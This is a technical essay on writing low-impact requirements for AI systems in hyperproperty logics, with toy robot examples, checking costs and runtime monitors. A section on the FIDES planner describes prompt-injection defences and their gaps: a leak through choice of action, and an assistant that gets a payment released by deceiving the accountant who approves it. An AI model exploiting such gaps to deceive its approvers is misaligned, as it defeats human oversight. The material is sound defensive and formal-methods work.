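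The lemma assumes that the agent is isolated but does not show how to isolate it. Isolation means that the agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs, and that a tool receives nothing from the agent except the input fixed when the call starts. An agent that could also make payments directly would violate NI1. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox without access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and with no network route except perhaps to its model provider. They add that isolation is sufficient but not necessary, because an agent can keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything the agent could do with that access and the required properties still hold.

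The lemma compares the agent with one that requested the same call and then did nothing else while it ran. This is an unusual baseline for impact, because the requested call runs in both executions. The agent has no effect on the protected part beyond its calls. The comparison exempts the calls themselves, such as bookings and payments, which the contract limits separately.

### Effects that are supposed to happen

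People use AI systems to change things, so a low-impact requirement needs exemptions. Rushby faced a similar difficulty with a device that encrypts network messages. Messages enter on the "Red" side and leave on the "Black" side. Their bodies pass through an encryption unit, and their headers pass through a bypass because the network has to read them. A policy that forbids Red from interfering with Black would block every message, but one that allows it would let Red send anything to Black directly.

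Rushby adopts a solution from Haigh and Young. When deleting Red's actions, the analyst keeps any that are followed by an action of the encryption unit or the bypass. Red may then influence Black, but only through those two components.

A designer could put a person in the same position. Suppose an assistant prepares payments and an accountant releases them. Purge then deletes only the assistant's actions that are not followed by a release, and the bank balance must be the same with and without them. The condition doesn't limit what the accountant releases, so it can be met even if the accountant approves everything without reading it or has been deceived by the assistant. Rushby likewise treats what the encryption unit and the bypass must do as a separate problem.

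Another way to permit effects is to exempt them after a certain event. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) treat a difference between two runs' public inputs as an excuse for any later difference in their outputs. Designers can add other excuses, such as the user logging in. For a robot, the owner's request to move the vase could be an excuse. But this kind of excuse ends the comparison permanently, so a robot once asked to move the vase could later smash it without violating the requirement. To prevent this, the designer would have to excuse only the vase's new location and keep comparing whether it is broken.

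Exemptions are common in security as well. Mullins argues that a total absence of information flow is rarely an interesting description even of confidentiality, because many applications meant to preserve confidentiality leak some information. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues analysed a range of formally verified systems and found that their noninterference specifications differ, often in small ways that complicate the security implications. A designer who uses noninterference to define low impact therefore has to specify which version.

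### Any difference, or how large a difference

A robot that shifts the vase by a millimetre violates noninterference, just as a robot that burns the house down does. This strictness makes sense for secrets, since an observer can piece together a password from many small hints, but a low-impact requirement usually allows some difference.

The unwinding proof fails if we call two states alike whenever they differ by at most ε. "Within ε" is not an equivalence relation, because s can be within ε of t, and t within ε of r, while s and r are 2ε apart. If each action of the AI system shifts the state by at most ε and no other step increases the difference, the two runs can be up to kε apart after k actions. If every action is followed by a step that can double the difference, the bound after ten actions is 2,046ε, so limiting the effect of each action may do little to limit the total effect when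 small differences grow.

The inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline followed into the future are equivalent at zero tolerance if the requirement covers every sequence of actions. This is because if deleting the AI system's latest action never changes the protected features, then or later, one can delete all its actions one at a time, from last to first, without changing the features. With a positive tolerance, the two baselines can also differ, because many small steps can each pass the stepwise comparison and together fail the comparison with inaction.

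Finkbeiner and colleagues come closer to measuring the size of an impact with a formula for Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Such a formula could allow the vase to be off its shelf for at most three steps. It counts the steps at which the runs differ but doesn't measure how much they differ, so the designer has to choose features that capture magnitude.

Being able to infer something is also different from having an effect. Suppose the robot comes indoors whenever a storm starts, and storms sometimes blow the vase off its shelf. Anyone who finds the vase broken can infer where the robot probably is, although the robot did not touch the vase. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, separates information flow from information sharing and calls the proper treatment of causal factors "very tricky". Deletion handles this case correctly for impact.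 The storm stays in the purged history, so the vase breaks there too, and the breakage does not count as the robot's impact.

### What builders of AI agents enforced instead

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner designed to give deterministic protection against prompt injection, in which text in an email or on a web page hijacks an agent. FIDES labels data as confidential or public and as trusted or untrusted, and checks the labels before each tool call. Low impact resembles the trust labels more than the confidentiality labels, because low impact and trust both concern whether one thing may influence another.

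They judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call to a tool that may write public data after any call to a tool that may read confidential data. An assistant that had opened one confidential email could no longer post in a public channel, even about an unrelated subject.

FIDES enforces explicit secrecy instead. This condition holds the agent's sequence of operations fixed and compares its effect on two data stores that have the same public data but may have different secrets. The public data must still match afterwards. However, the agent's choice of sequence may depend on a secret. If an agent reads a salary and books the large meeting room when the salary is above some threshold and the small one otherwise, the booking reveals whether the salary is above the threshold, and explicit secrecy permits this. The model also leaves out timing and the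 length of network packets. With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark and, using GPT-4o, completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner.

Explicit secrecy works much less well as a model for low impact. It keeps the agent's operations fixed and varies the data, while the inaction baseline changes what the AI system does. Suppose an AI system labels an archive "obsolete" and a script deletes every archive with that label. The deletion doesn't violate a rule against copying the AI system's output to the archive's location, because none of its text ends up there.

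FIDES also allows limited exemptions. A separate language model, which cannot call tools, can read an untrusted document and return only an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. A policy may then let a yes-or-no answer influence a consequential action, because it carries at most one bit of information. This limits how much an attacker can communicate to the agent, but not the size of the consequences. A yes-or-no answer can decide whether a company pays an invoice, and that invoice could be for ten dollars or ten million.

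## How is the requirement written in temporal logic when the model contains no chance?

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the ordinary logic of "always" and "eventually", applies to one trace at a time, so it cannot express the inaction requirement. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extended it to HyperLTL, whose formulas pick several traces and compare them. HyperLTL was intended for security policies, and nobody seems to have published a HyperLTL formula for AI impact, but the inaction requirement translates into a short one.

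### Picking traces and comparing them

A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers, where ∀π means "for every trace π" and ∃π means "there is a trace π". An LTL formula follows, with each proposition labeled by a trace, so broken_π is true at a step if the vase is broken at that step of π. The LTL formula can use G (always), F (eventually), X φ (φ holds at the next step) and φ W ψ ("weak until"), which means that φ holds until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. These operators move along all the traces together, so a formula compares step 5 of one trace with step 5 of another.

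A model without chance is like an MDP, except that each state and action lead to a set of possible next states with no probabilities. In the house with the vase and the cat, a state gets the label "noop" if the robot did nothing in the latest step, "left" if the cat is on the left shelf, and "broken" if the vase is broken. The starting state also gets the label "noop". The labels don't show which shelf the vase is on. If the vase starts on the left shelf, the model has four traces.

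| Robot | Cat jumps | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the vase | left | noop | noop | noop, left, broken |
| leaves the vase | right | noop | noop | noop |
| moves the vase | left | noop | (no label) | noop, left |
| moves the vase | right | noop | (no label) | noop, broken |

A first attempt might require that any two traces agree about the vase:

∀π. ∀π′. G(broken_π ↔ broken_π′)

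This fails because of the cat. The first two traces differ although the robot does nothing in either. Requiring the robot to be idle in π′ does not help, since it is already idle in both traces of that pair. The formula also has to match what the cat does:

∀π. ∀π′. (G(left_π ↔ left_π′) ∧ G noop_π′) → G(broken_π ↔ broken_π′)

Only four of the sixteen ordered pairs of traces meet the two conditions on the left of the arrow. Each of these matches a trace with the idle trace in which the cat makes the same jump. Two of them match an idle trace with itself and pass. The other two fail, because moving the vase prevents it from breaking when the cat jumps left and causes it to break when the cat jumps right. If the robot's policy is to leave the vase alone, only the idle traces remain and the formula holds.

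When the cat was equally likely to jump either way, the robot that moves the vase met the probabilistic requirement. It fails the HyperLTL formula because the formula compares each jump separately. A designer who objects only to extra breakage can replace the last part of the formula with G(broken_π → broken_π′), but the robot still fails, because when the cat jumps to the right, the vase breaks only if the robot has moved it.

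For any world model, let in_π = in_π′ mean that the environment's inputs agree at the current step, and let close(π, π′) mean that the observed features are within tolerance. The inaction formula is then

∀π. ∀π′. (G(in_π = in_π′) ∧ G noop_π′) → G close(π, π′)

The formula has a loophole, since it excuses any pair of traces whose inputs eventually differ, even if the difference comes after the damage. Suppose the robot breaks the vase and jams the front door, and that with the robot off a visitor always comes in the next day. No trace with the jammed door agrees forever with an idle trace, so the formula never compares them. Weak until closes the gap:

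∀π. ∀π′. close(π, π′) W (in_π ≠ in_π′ ∨ ¬noop_π′)

Here the features must stay close up to the first step where the inputs differ or the AI system acts in π′, as in the 2-safety version of the requirement. The two formulas agree on models that accept every input sequence whatever the AI system does.

If the model has no idle traces, the first formula holds trivially. The weak-until version still compares the features until the AI system first acts in π′, but it places no limit on later steps. A separate formula can check that the model has enough idle traces:

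∀π. ∃π′. G(noop_π′ ∧ in_π = in_π′)

Every trace then has an idle partner with the same inputs. The check also reveals the mistake of treating the cat's jump as an input when the robot's noise causes it, because no idle trace contains that jump.

Clarkson and colleagues do something similar in one step for a security condition called noninference. Their formula, ∀π. ∃π′. (G λ_π′) ∧ π =_L π′, requires every trace to have a partner in which all secret inputs are a dummy value λ and everything visible to ordinary users is the same. If the dummy value is the no-op and the visible part is the features and inputs, the formula requires zero impact.

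The starting-state baseline needs one trace and therefore only LTL:

∀π. (broken_π → G broken_π) ∧ (¬broken_π → G ¬broken_π)

Two of the four traces violate this, one of them with an idle robot.

### Branching off at every step

The stepwise baseline skips only the AI system's latest action, so the comparison run has to start wherever the system has got to. HyperLTL picks all its traces at the beginning. HyperCTL*, the other logic that Clarkson and colleagues introduced, allows quantifiers anywhere in a formula, and a run picked in the middle starts from the current state of the run picked just before it. The simplest stepwise formula is

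∀π. G ∀π′. (X noop_π′ ∧ X(in_π = in_π′)) → X close(π, π′)

At every step of every run, the requirement compares the next state with the one that would follow if the AI system did nothing and the environment acted as it did in that run. As before, the robot that moves the vase satisfies the requirement.

To catch delayed effects, both runs have to continue with inaction:

∀π. G ∀π′. (X ¬noop_π ∧ X X G noop_π ∧ X G noop_π′ ∧ X G(in_π = in_π′)) → G close(π, π′)

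In π the AI system takes one more action and then does nothing forever, and in π′ it does nothing from now on. Because π ranges over all runs, it includes those where the system acts normally up to any chosen step and then stops, provided the model lets it stop at any time. The robot now fails the requirement, because after the same jump the vase is broken in only one of the two runs.

Because of the last G, a difference in a hundred years counts as much as one tomorrow. Krakovna and colleagues use penalties that discount later differences. They also describe a method by Turner and colleagues that compares the two continuations at a single later step. A designer can imitate this method by replacing G close(π, π′) with k copies of X in front of close(π, π′), but the requirement then does not cover effects that appear after step k.

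The quantifier inside G is necessary, as two more houses show. In both, the vase ends up on one of the two shelves in the first step, and no label records which. The robot may then act once, and the cat always jumps left. The robot's only possible action is to dust the vase in the first house and to move it to the other shelf in the second. In both houses, the robot may act or not and the vase may end up broken or whole, so the houses have the same four traces. Whether a HyperLTL formula holds depends only on the set of traces, so every HyperLTL formula has the same truth value in both. The stepwise formula with continuations holds in the first house and fails in the second. It needs the condition X ¬noop_π, without which it would also compare runs that differ only in where the vase landed.

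Designers who want to stay with HyperLTL can work around this by giving every state its own label. Two traces are then in the same state exactly when their labels agree, and a formula can use that agreement in place of branching. This requires the labels to include everything in the model.

The older logic CTL* also allows quantifiers inside temporal operators, but as Clarkson and colleagues explain, its formulas can refer to only one run at a time. Quantifying over a second run discards the first, so a formula can't compare the two.

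A close precedent in the security literature is the "hide" operator of the logic SecLTL. At a given moment, "hide" compares the current run with every run that starts from the same state, differs only in the secret inputs of the next step, and receives the same inputs afterwards. An observer must see no difference between these runs until a release condition becomes true. If the AI system's actions are the secret inputs, this is a stepwise comparison in which the system skips one action and then takes the same later actions, instead of stopping. Clarkson and colleagues show how to write "hide" in HyperCTL*, and say that HyperLTL cannot express everything SecLTL can.

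### Distances

HyperLTL propositions are true or false, so a formula cannot subtract one temperature from another. A single threshold, such as "the room is warmer than 25 degrees", is a poor measure of how far apart two temperatures are, because it treats rooms at 25 and 26 degrees as different but rooms at 5 and 24 degrees as the same.

A ladder of thresholds does better. Suppose the temperature is a whole number from 0 to 40 and the tolerance is 2 degrees. The designer adds a proposition "at least k" for each k from 1 to 40 and defines close(π, π′) as the conjunction, for k from 1 to 38, of

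(at least k+2)_π → (at least k)_π′ and (at least k+2)_π′ → (at least k)_π

If π is at 21 degrees and π′ at 18, the first implication fails for k = 19. If π is at 20 instead, all the implications hold. This method takes 76 implications and is exact for whole degrees. A finer scale needs more propositions, and a tolerance for the sum of several features needs a ladder for that sum.

The Hamming distance between two runs is the number of steps at which they differ. The formula that limits it is nested, with one more layer for each permitted difference. In Finkbeiner's version, "at most zero differences" means "always the same", and "at most d differences" means "the same until a step where they differ, after which there are at most d − 1 more".

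For quantities that vary continuously, engineers use signal temporal logic (STL), whose propositions are inequalities between real numbers and whose operators carry time limits. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give the example of a vehicle that must always stay at least a minimum distance from an obstacle. That distance lies between two things in the same run. HyperSTL adds quantifiers over runs, and its inequalities may take values from several runs at once, according to *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025). The tolerance then becomes a single proposition. If x is the position of the vase, the last part of the inaction formula is

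G |x_π − x_π′| ≤ ε

The time limits let a robot pick up the vase to dust under it, as long as the vase is back within ten minutes:

G(|x_π − x_π′| > ε → F[0,10] |x_π − x_π′| ≤ ε)

Here F[0,10] means "within the next ten minutes". A model with real-valued states has infinitely many states, so algorithms that search a finite model no longer apply directly.

### A parcel that arrives one step late

Suppose a courier comes to the house at step 1. With the robot off, the parcel is on the table from step 2. With the robot on, the courier waits for it to cross the hallway, and the parcel is on the table from step 3. HyperLTL compares the two traces at the same step, and at step 2 only one of them has a parcel on the table, so the inaction formula fails, even though most people would say that the robot had no impact worth mentioning.

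The same problem arises in security research. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a small program that chooses between two branches depending on a secret. Both branches update the output in the same way, but one writes to an auxiliary variable first, so its output changes one step later. The program satisfies the original definition of observational determinism, which compares sequences of outputs, but violates the HyperLTL version.

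For the parcel, a designer can stay in HyperLTL and write the permitted delay into the formula. Once the parcel is on the table it stays there, so it is enough to replace the last part with

G(parcel_π′ → X parcel_π) ∧ G(parcel_π → parcel_π′)

The parcel may then arrive up to one step later than in the idle trace, but not earlier. Allowing a delay of up to d steps takes d copies of X. This works less well when a feature changes back and forth or when the robot causes several delays that add up.

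Asynchronous logics remove the common clock. A stuttering of a trace is the same trace with some of its states repeated, as if it had paused there. In the version of asynchronous HyperLTL that Beutner and Finkbeiner use, a formula picks traces and then picks stutterings of them, where β ▶ π means that β is a stuttering of π. One might try to write the inaction requirement as

∀π. ∀π′. ∃β ▶ π. ∃β′ ▶ π′. (G(in_β = in_β′) ∧ G noop_β′) → G close(β, β′)

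This formula is useless because it can be satisfied by picking a stuttering in which the cat jumps a step later in β than in β′. The inputs then disagree for one step, so the condition on the left of the arrow is false and the whole formula is true whatever happened to the vase. Observational determinism avoids this problem because its condition concerns only the first state, which no stuttering changes. The same approach works here if the model fixes the environment's inputs in advance and records them in the label of the first state. The formula can then compare the inputs using only those labels. The condition G noop_β′ can stay, since repeating states does not change whether the robot is always idle.

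With this repair the late parcel passes, because β′ can pause for a step while the courier waits in β. A parcel that never arrives still fails. No trace can pause forever, so β′ reaches the moment when the parcel is on the table, and β never does. However, the formula puts no limit on the delay. An ambulance that arrives an hour late passes, and so does a robot that smashes a vase today when the cat would have broken it next year.

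Other asynchronous logics control time differently. *A Temporal Logic for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (Baumeister et al., 2021) introduces asynchronous HyperLTL, in which a "trajectory" determines which traces move and which wait at each step. *Expressiveness and Decidability of Temporal Logics for Asynchronous Hyperproperties* (2022) explains Stuttering HyperLTL, in which the designer lists some LTL formulas and the temporal operators skip the steps at which none of them changes truth value. If the designer listed only "the parcel is on the table", the operators would skip the courier's wait. Context HyperLTL lets time pass on some traces while others stand still. According to *Unifying Asynchronous Logics for Hyperproperties* (2024), it is useful for requirements with bounded response times, such as the ambulance's.

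An algorithm can check any HyperLTL formula on any finite model, but Baumeister and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do the same for asynchronous HyperLTL. *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* (Regaud and Zimmermann, 2026) shows that this problem is equivalent to deciding which statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are true, which is far harder than the halting problem. The same holds for Stuttering HyperLTL, Context HyperLTL and the logic that combines them, and *The Complexity of Generalized HyperLTL with Stuttering and Contexts* (2025) reports the result for the combined logic. Checking remains decidable for restricted versions of some of these logics.

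Beutner and Finkbeiner partly solve this problem by turning the check into a game. A refuter builds the traces that follow "for every", one step at a time. A verifier builds the traces that follow "there is" and decides when each stuttering introduced by "there is" moves on or pauses. In the parcel example, the refuter builds both the run with the robot and the idle run, and the verifier pauses the idle run for one extra step. The verifier wins if the features are close at every step. If the verifier has a winning strategy, the formula holds. If not, the formula may still hold, because the verifier has to decide without knowing what the refuter will do next. For some classes of formulas, the verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the formula holds.

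Clarkson and colleagues sketch another method that stays within HyperLTL. It lets the model pause at any state and compares only pairs of traces whose visible changes happen at the same steps. Using it for impact would be a mistake. If the vase breaks in one trace and never changes in the other, pausing cannot align the changes, so the formula would not compare the pairs that matter most.

### Several possible baseline runs

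The inaction formula relies on inputs to pick out the right idle trace. If the model doesn't record the inputs, or the AI system influences them, many idle traces may be candidates. Two simple formulas are

∀π. ∀π′. G noop_π′ → G close(π, π′)

∀π. ∃π′. G noop_π′ ∧ G close(π, π′)

The first formula requires every idle trace to be close to what happened, and the second requires only one. The first fails even for a robot that never moves if two idle traces differ by more than the tolerance, as they do in a house with an unpredictable cat. The second can allow a robot to smash a vase, because a single idle trace in which the vase also breaks may be close enough to satisfy it.

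*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) takes a third approach, based on the philosopher David Lewis's view that "if A had been true, B would have been true" is about the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. In the paper's logic, the worlds are traces. Trace s is at least as close to the actual trace as trace t if t differs from the actual trace everywhere that s does, counting only differences in the propositions the designer chooses to track.

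The statement "had the robot always done nothing, the vase would still have broken" is written (G noop) □→ (F broken). A low-impact requirement for the vase can then be that if it broke, it would have broken anyway, and if it did not break, it would not have broken had the robot done nothing. The part after □→ can describe only the alternative trace and cannot compare it with the actual one, so a numerical tolerance has to be written out case by case.

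The table compares four robots. The vase is on the left shelf, and the tracked proposition is which way the cat jumps.

| Robot | All idle traces close | Some idle trace close | Idle traces with same inputs close | Closest idle traces agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing; the cat may jump either way | violated | met | met | met |
| Smashes the vase as the cat jumps either way | violated | met | violated | violated |
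| Scares the cat onto the left shelf; otherwise it always jumps right | violated | violated | met | violated |
| Scares the cat onto the left shelf; otherwise it may jump either way | violated | met | met | met |

Comparing each trace with the closest idle traces classifies the first three robots correctly. It does better than matching inputs on the third because every trace has a comparison as long as some idle trace exists. For that robot, the closest idle trace has a different jump, and the vase survives in it. If the model has no idle traces, the statement is true by default, so the model still has to include them.

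The result depends on what the designer tracks. Suppose the second robot smashes the vase as the cat jumps right, and the designer tracks both the jump and whether the vase is broken. In one idle trace the cat jumps right and the vase is intact, and in another the cat jumps left and the vase is broken. Each differs from the actual trace where the other matches it, so neither is closer. Under Lewis's unmodified definition, "the vase would still have broken" and "the vase would not have broken" are then both true, because each needs to hold in only one closest trace. Finkbeiner and Siber propose a stricter operator, "Universal Would", which requires all the closest traces to agree. Under it both statements are false, and the robot fails the requirement. They give a similar example with an elevator.

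Sometimes there is no closest trace that meets the condition. An example is "if the robot had stopped for good at some point, the house would have stayed tidy", where traces are compared by the robot's actions. If the robot never stops in the actual trace, then a trace in which it stops on Tuesday is closer to the actual one than a trace in which it stops on Monday, stopping on Wednesday is closer still, and so on. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore look for a point in such a chain after which every closer trace that meets the condition also has the stated result. They show that an algorithm can decide such statements on any trace that ends in a repeating loop, if ordinary temporal formulas define the similarity and the set of possible traces.

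The closest-trace approach fails for the fourth robot, because the robot's noise only makes the cat do something it might have done anyway. For any run with a broken vase, there is an idle run with the same jump and a broken vase. Judging how much the robot is to blame therefore requires probabilities. The robot made little difference if the cat would have jumped left nine times in ten anyway, but it is almost entirely to blame if the cat would have done so only once in a thousand times.

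## What does checking cost when the model contains no chance?

On a finite model without chance, some HyperLTL formulas, including the inaction requirement, take about as much computation to check as an ordinary safety condition, while others are infeasible to check. The "some baseline run" variant lets a robot smash vases, and it also takes far more computation to check than the inaction requirement.

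### Two copies of the house

Self-composition turns the inaction requirement into a property of single runs. Finkbeiner (2021), in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes it as an early insight, older than the logics for hyperproperties, that let ordinary model checkers verify noninterference. For low impact, each state of the combined model is a pair (s, t), where s is the world with the AI system acting and t is the world without it. Both copies start in s₀. At every step the environment gives the same input e to both copies, the AI system takes some action a in the first copy, and the second copy gets the no-op:

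(s, t) → (s′, t′), where s′ can follow s under a and e, and t′ can follow t under the no-op and e

The requirement becomes "always close(s, t)", so the checker only has to look for a reachable pair (s, t) whose features are too far apart. If a can be any action, the result covers every policy. To check a single policy, the checker also has to include that policy's memory in the first copy.

The house with the vase and the cat has seven states and therefore 49 pairs, but only seven pairs are reachable. These are the starting pair, two pairs after the robot has acted, and four after the cat has jumped. In two of the last four, the vase is broken in only one copy, so the robot that may move the vase fails the check.

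This search decides the weak-until formula, which stops comparing two runs once their inputs differ. For the formula that compares only runs whose inputs agree forever, the checker must also confirm that a bad pair can keep receiving common inputs forever. When a difference may appear but must later disappear, the checker looks for loops instead. If a difference could last for more steps than there are pairs, some pair would occur twice, and the model could repeat that loop forever without the difference disappearing. So if every difference in a finite model eventually disappears, there is a common limit on how long differences last, though it may be very large.

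### A million million pairs

A model with n states has n² pairs of states, so checking a model with a million states requires visiting up to a trillion pairs. A program that handles ten million pairs a second would need about 28 hours to visit them all, and 125 gigabytes just to record which ones it has visited. Adding ten yes-or-no features to the model multiplies the number of pairs by about a million.

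Often far fewer pairs are reachable than the total, because both copies start in the same state and receive the same inputs. If the AI system can make only three yes-or-no features differ, each state has at most eight partners, so a million states give at most eight million pairs.

Symbolic methods describe the model as a circuit over its features and reason about large sets of states at once, without listing them. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey by Finkbeiner, describes the tool MCHyper, which builds a circuit from several copies of the system and a monitor that recognises violations, then runs a standard model checker on it. For the inaction requirement, a model with 20 yes-or-no features becomes one with 40, plus the monitor. The circuit roughly doubles in size, but in the worst case checking time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

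A designer can also supply an invariant, a condition on pairs of states that holds at the start, still holds after every joint step and implies closeness. It can be proved by checking single steps. Rushby's unwinding relation works this way, but it must be an equivalence relation, which rules out "within ε". An invariant that directly compares the actual run with the baseline run does not have that restriction. Suppose a room loses half of any temperature difference at each step, and the AI system's equipment can add or remove at most one degree. If the two copies differ by at most 2 degrees now, they differ by at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees after the next step. This one line of arithmetic proves a tolerance of 2 degrees for runs of any length and a model of any size. Finding such an invariant is the hard part, and some requirements that hold have no simple one.

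### What the quantifiers cost

NL (nondeterministic logarithmic space) is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, if it may guess and only one series of guesses has to succeed. Every problem in NL is also in P. An algorithm for the inaction requirement can guess a path through the pairs to a violation, one step at a time. It has to store only the current pair, which takes 40 bits for a million states, and a step counter of about the same length.

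For formulas that use only "for every", *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) shows that checking is NL-complete in the size of the model and PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula, the same as for LTL. For low impact, the formula adds only modest work, even with a long ladder of temperature thresholds, because the checker evaluates the ladder once per pair. Allowing a feature to lag by up to d steps can add much more work, because the checker may have to store what happened at each of the last d steps, which gives up to 2^d cases.

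This method does not work for the "some baseline run" variant. A run violates that variant if every idle run eventually drifts away from it, and different idle runs can drift away at different times. The checker therefore follows the actual run together with the set of all states that an idle run could be in while having stayed close so far, rather than a single idle run. If that set becomes empty, the requirement fails. If it never does, some idle run stays close forever, because each state has only finitely many successors.

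The robot that smashes the vase as the cat jumps right passes the check. Before the jump, the set contains one state, with the vase whole on the left shelf. After the jump, an idle run could have a broken vase (if the cat jumped left) or a whole one (if it jumped right). Only the broken vase matches the robot's run, but one match is enough.

A model with a million states has 2^1,000,000 subsets of states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Writing down one subset takes only 125 kilobytes, which is why the problem is in PSPACE, but checking can still take an extremely long time. The survey lists checking formulas with one switch between "for every" and "there is" as PSPACE-complete in the size of the model. With two switches, checking can require memory exponential in the number of states.

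Nobody seems to have published a classification of impact requirements on this scale, but their quantifiers and the searches described here determine it.

| Requirement | Quantifiers | What the search remembers | Cost in the size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the starting state | ∀ | one state | NL |
| Close to every idle run with the same inputs | ∀∀ | a pair of states | NL |
| Stepwise, followed into the future | ∀ G ∀ | a pair of states | NL |
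| Close to some idle run | ∀∃ | a state and a set of states | PSPACE |
| Every run has an idle partner with the same inputs | ∀∃ | a state and a set of states | PSPACE |

The stepwise formula needs HyperCTL*. Under the general theorem of Clarkson and colleagues, temporal operators such as G count as an extra alternation, so the theorem gives only a PSPACE bound. A direct search gives a tighter bound. From each reachable state, it takes one step with the AI system's action and one with the no-op, then follows the two resulting states as a pair while both copies take only no-ops.

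The last row of the table is the check that a model contains enough idle runs for the inaction requirement to mean anything. In general, this check is computationally harder than checking the requirement itself. Designers can avoid it by building the model so that every state accepts every environment input together with the no-op, which guarantees that the idle runs exist. A program can confirm this property one state at a time.

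The difficulty of checking also depends on the shape of the model. On acyclic models, the survey puts formulas of the form "for every run there is a run" in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short proof. A requirement that covers only the next T steps produces such a model if each state also records the time, which multiplies the number of states by T. The short proof of a violation is one run of the AI system, and checking that no idle run stays close to it takes polynomial time. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) reports a similar effect for ordinary LTL, whose worst case comes from models where two different loops share a region that the system can keep revisiting.

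### What tools manage

Clarkson and colleagues' 2014 prototype handled models of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less, but they said it did not scale to 1,000. Later tools are better, but properties that switch from "for every" to "there is" are still difficult for them to check. *AutoHyper* (2023) presents a tool that lists states explicitly and tests it on generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public behaviour of the other. On a program with 17 states, all four solvers tested took less than a second. On one with 65 states, three took between 0.56 and 22.73 seconds, and the fourth did not finish within a minute.

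The extra computation can prevent false alarms. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) models a conference where an editor decides on papers after reading the reviews. Noninterference failed as soon as the editor could choose arbitrarily among the reviewers' recommendations, although no secret had leaked. Generalized noninterference held for this editor and failed only when the editor also looked at reviews of other papers. The editor's arbitrary choices cause the same problem as the unpredictable cat, which makes "every idle run is close" fail even for a robot that never moves.

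A designer can often get the same tolerance of unpredictability without the extra computation that "there is" requires, by supplying a rule that picks the baseline run as the actual run unfolds. The checker then goes back to following pairs of runs. "Give the idle copy the same inputs" is such a rule, and in a deterministic model it picks exactly one idle run. MCHyper relies on its users to supply such a rule for "there is". If the rule works, the requirement holds. If it fails, the requirement may still hold, because a better rule may exist.

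### Could any system meet the clause?

Model checking tests whether a given model meets a requirement, while satisfiability checking tests whether any set of traces could meet it. A designer might use satisfiability checking to find out whether a low-impact clause contradicts the task, or whether one version of the clause implies another, since A implies B exactly when no set of traces satisfies "A and not B".

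If a formula's only trace quantifier is "for every", satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as for LTL. Such a formula still holds when traces are removed, so if any system satisfies it, a system with a single trace does too. An algorithm can therefore replace π′ by π and test an ordinary LTL formula. For the inaction requirement, this test is uninformative because it only checks that a trace is close to itself.

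To learn more, the designer has to require that certain runs exist, for example one in which the robot finishes its job and an idle one with the same inputs. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) shows that satisfiability is decidable for formulas that begin with "there is" and continue with "for every". The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. But requiring every run to have an idle partner reverses that order, and the same paper shows that satisfiability is undecidable for any class that contains all "for every, there is" formulas. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2023) proves that satisfiability for full HyperLTL is as hard as deciding arithmetic statements that begin "there is a set of whole numbers such that…". For HyperCTL\*, the statements may begin with a set of sets of numbers. Clarkson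 and colleagues showed that HyperCTL\* satisfiability is at least as hard as the halting problem even when only finite models are allowed.

More can be checked when the part after the quantifiers is a safety condition, as in "close until the inputs differ". The survey reports that an algorithm can then always detect when no system meets the formula, but it may run forever if one does. Giving the task a deadline makes it a safety condition too, so a designer can eventually find any contradiction between the task and the clause.

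Undecidability also affects attempts to replace "some idle run" with a condition that is easier to check. *Verifying Hyperliveness* warns that rewriting such a formula with only "for every" takes deep knowledge of the system and is error-prone, and that no algorithm can check in general whether the new formula implies the old one.

Designers usually ask the narrower question of whether a given world model allows a policy that meets the requirement. The survey calls this problem controller synthesis, and it is decidable for HyperLTL. The algorithm removes some of the transitions that the system controls until the formula holds. For low impact, it could remove the no-op, and the inaction requirement would then hold only because no idle run is left. The designer has to mark the no-op as a transition that the algorithm may not remove.

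### Watching a system that is already running

Checking in advance is impossible if the model is too large or the AI system's policy is unavailable, so a designer may want a monitor for the deployed system. The monitor observes only runs with the AI system on, but the inaction requirement compares them with runs that never happened.

A monitor that only observes runs can report a violation of a formula with only "for every", but it can never certify compliance, because the next run might break the rule. If the formula requires that some idle run is close, the monitor can usually do neither, because a later idle run may turn out to be close enough, or a later run may have no idle run close to it.

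Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, add generators, functions that construct traces from the observed ones while the monitor runs. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded the work in part through its Safeguarded AI programme. The paper is about security and concurrency, but one of its examples is very close to a no-op baseline. In secure multi-execution, a second copy of a program receives the same public inputs and default values in place of the secrets, and the monitor compares the public outputs. The simulation that replays a run's recorded inputs with the AI system idle is also a generator. If idle(π) is the set of runs it returns for π, the requirement becomes

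∀π ∈ observed runs. ∀π′ ∈ idle(π). G close(π, π′)

Chalupa and colleagues prove when a constructed trace can replace a real one. A generator used for "for every" must return every run the system could produce, though it may return others too, while a generator used for "there is" must return only runs the system could produce. Under these conditions, if the formula with the generator holds, so does the original. Negating the formula gives the corresponding condition for alarms.

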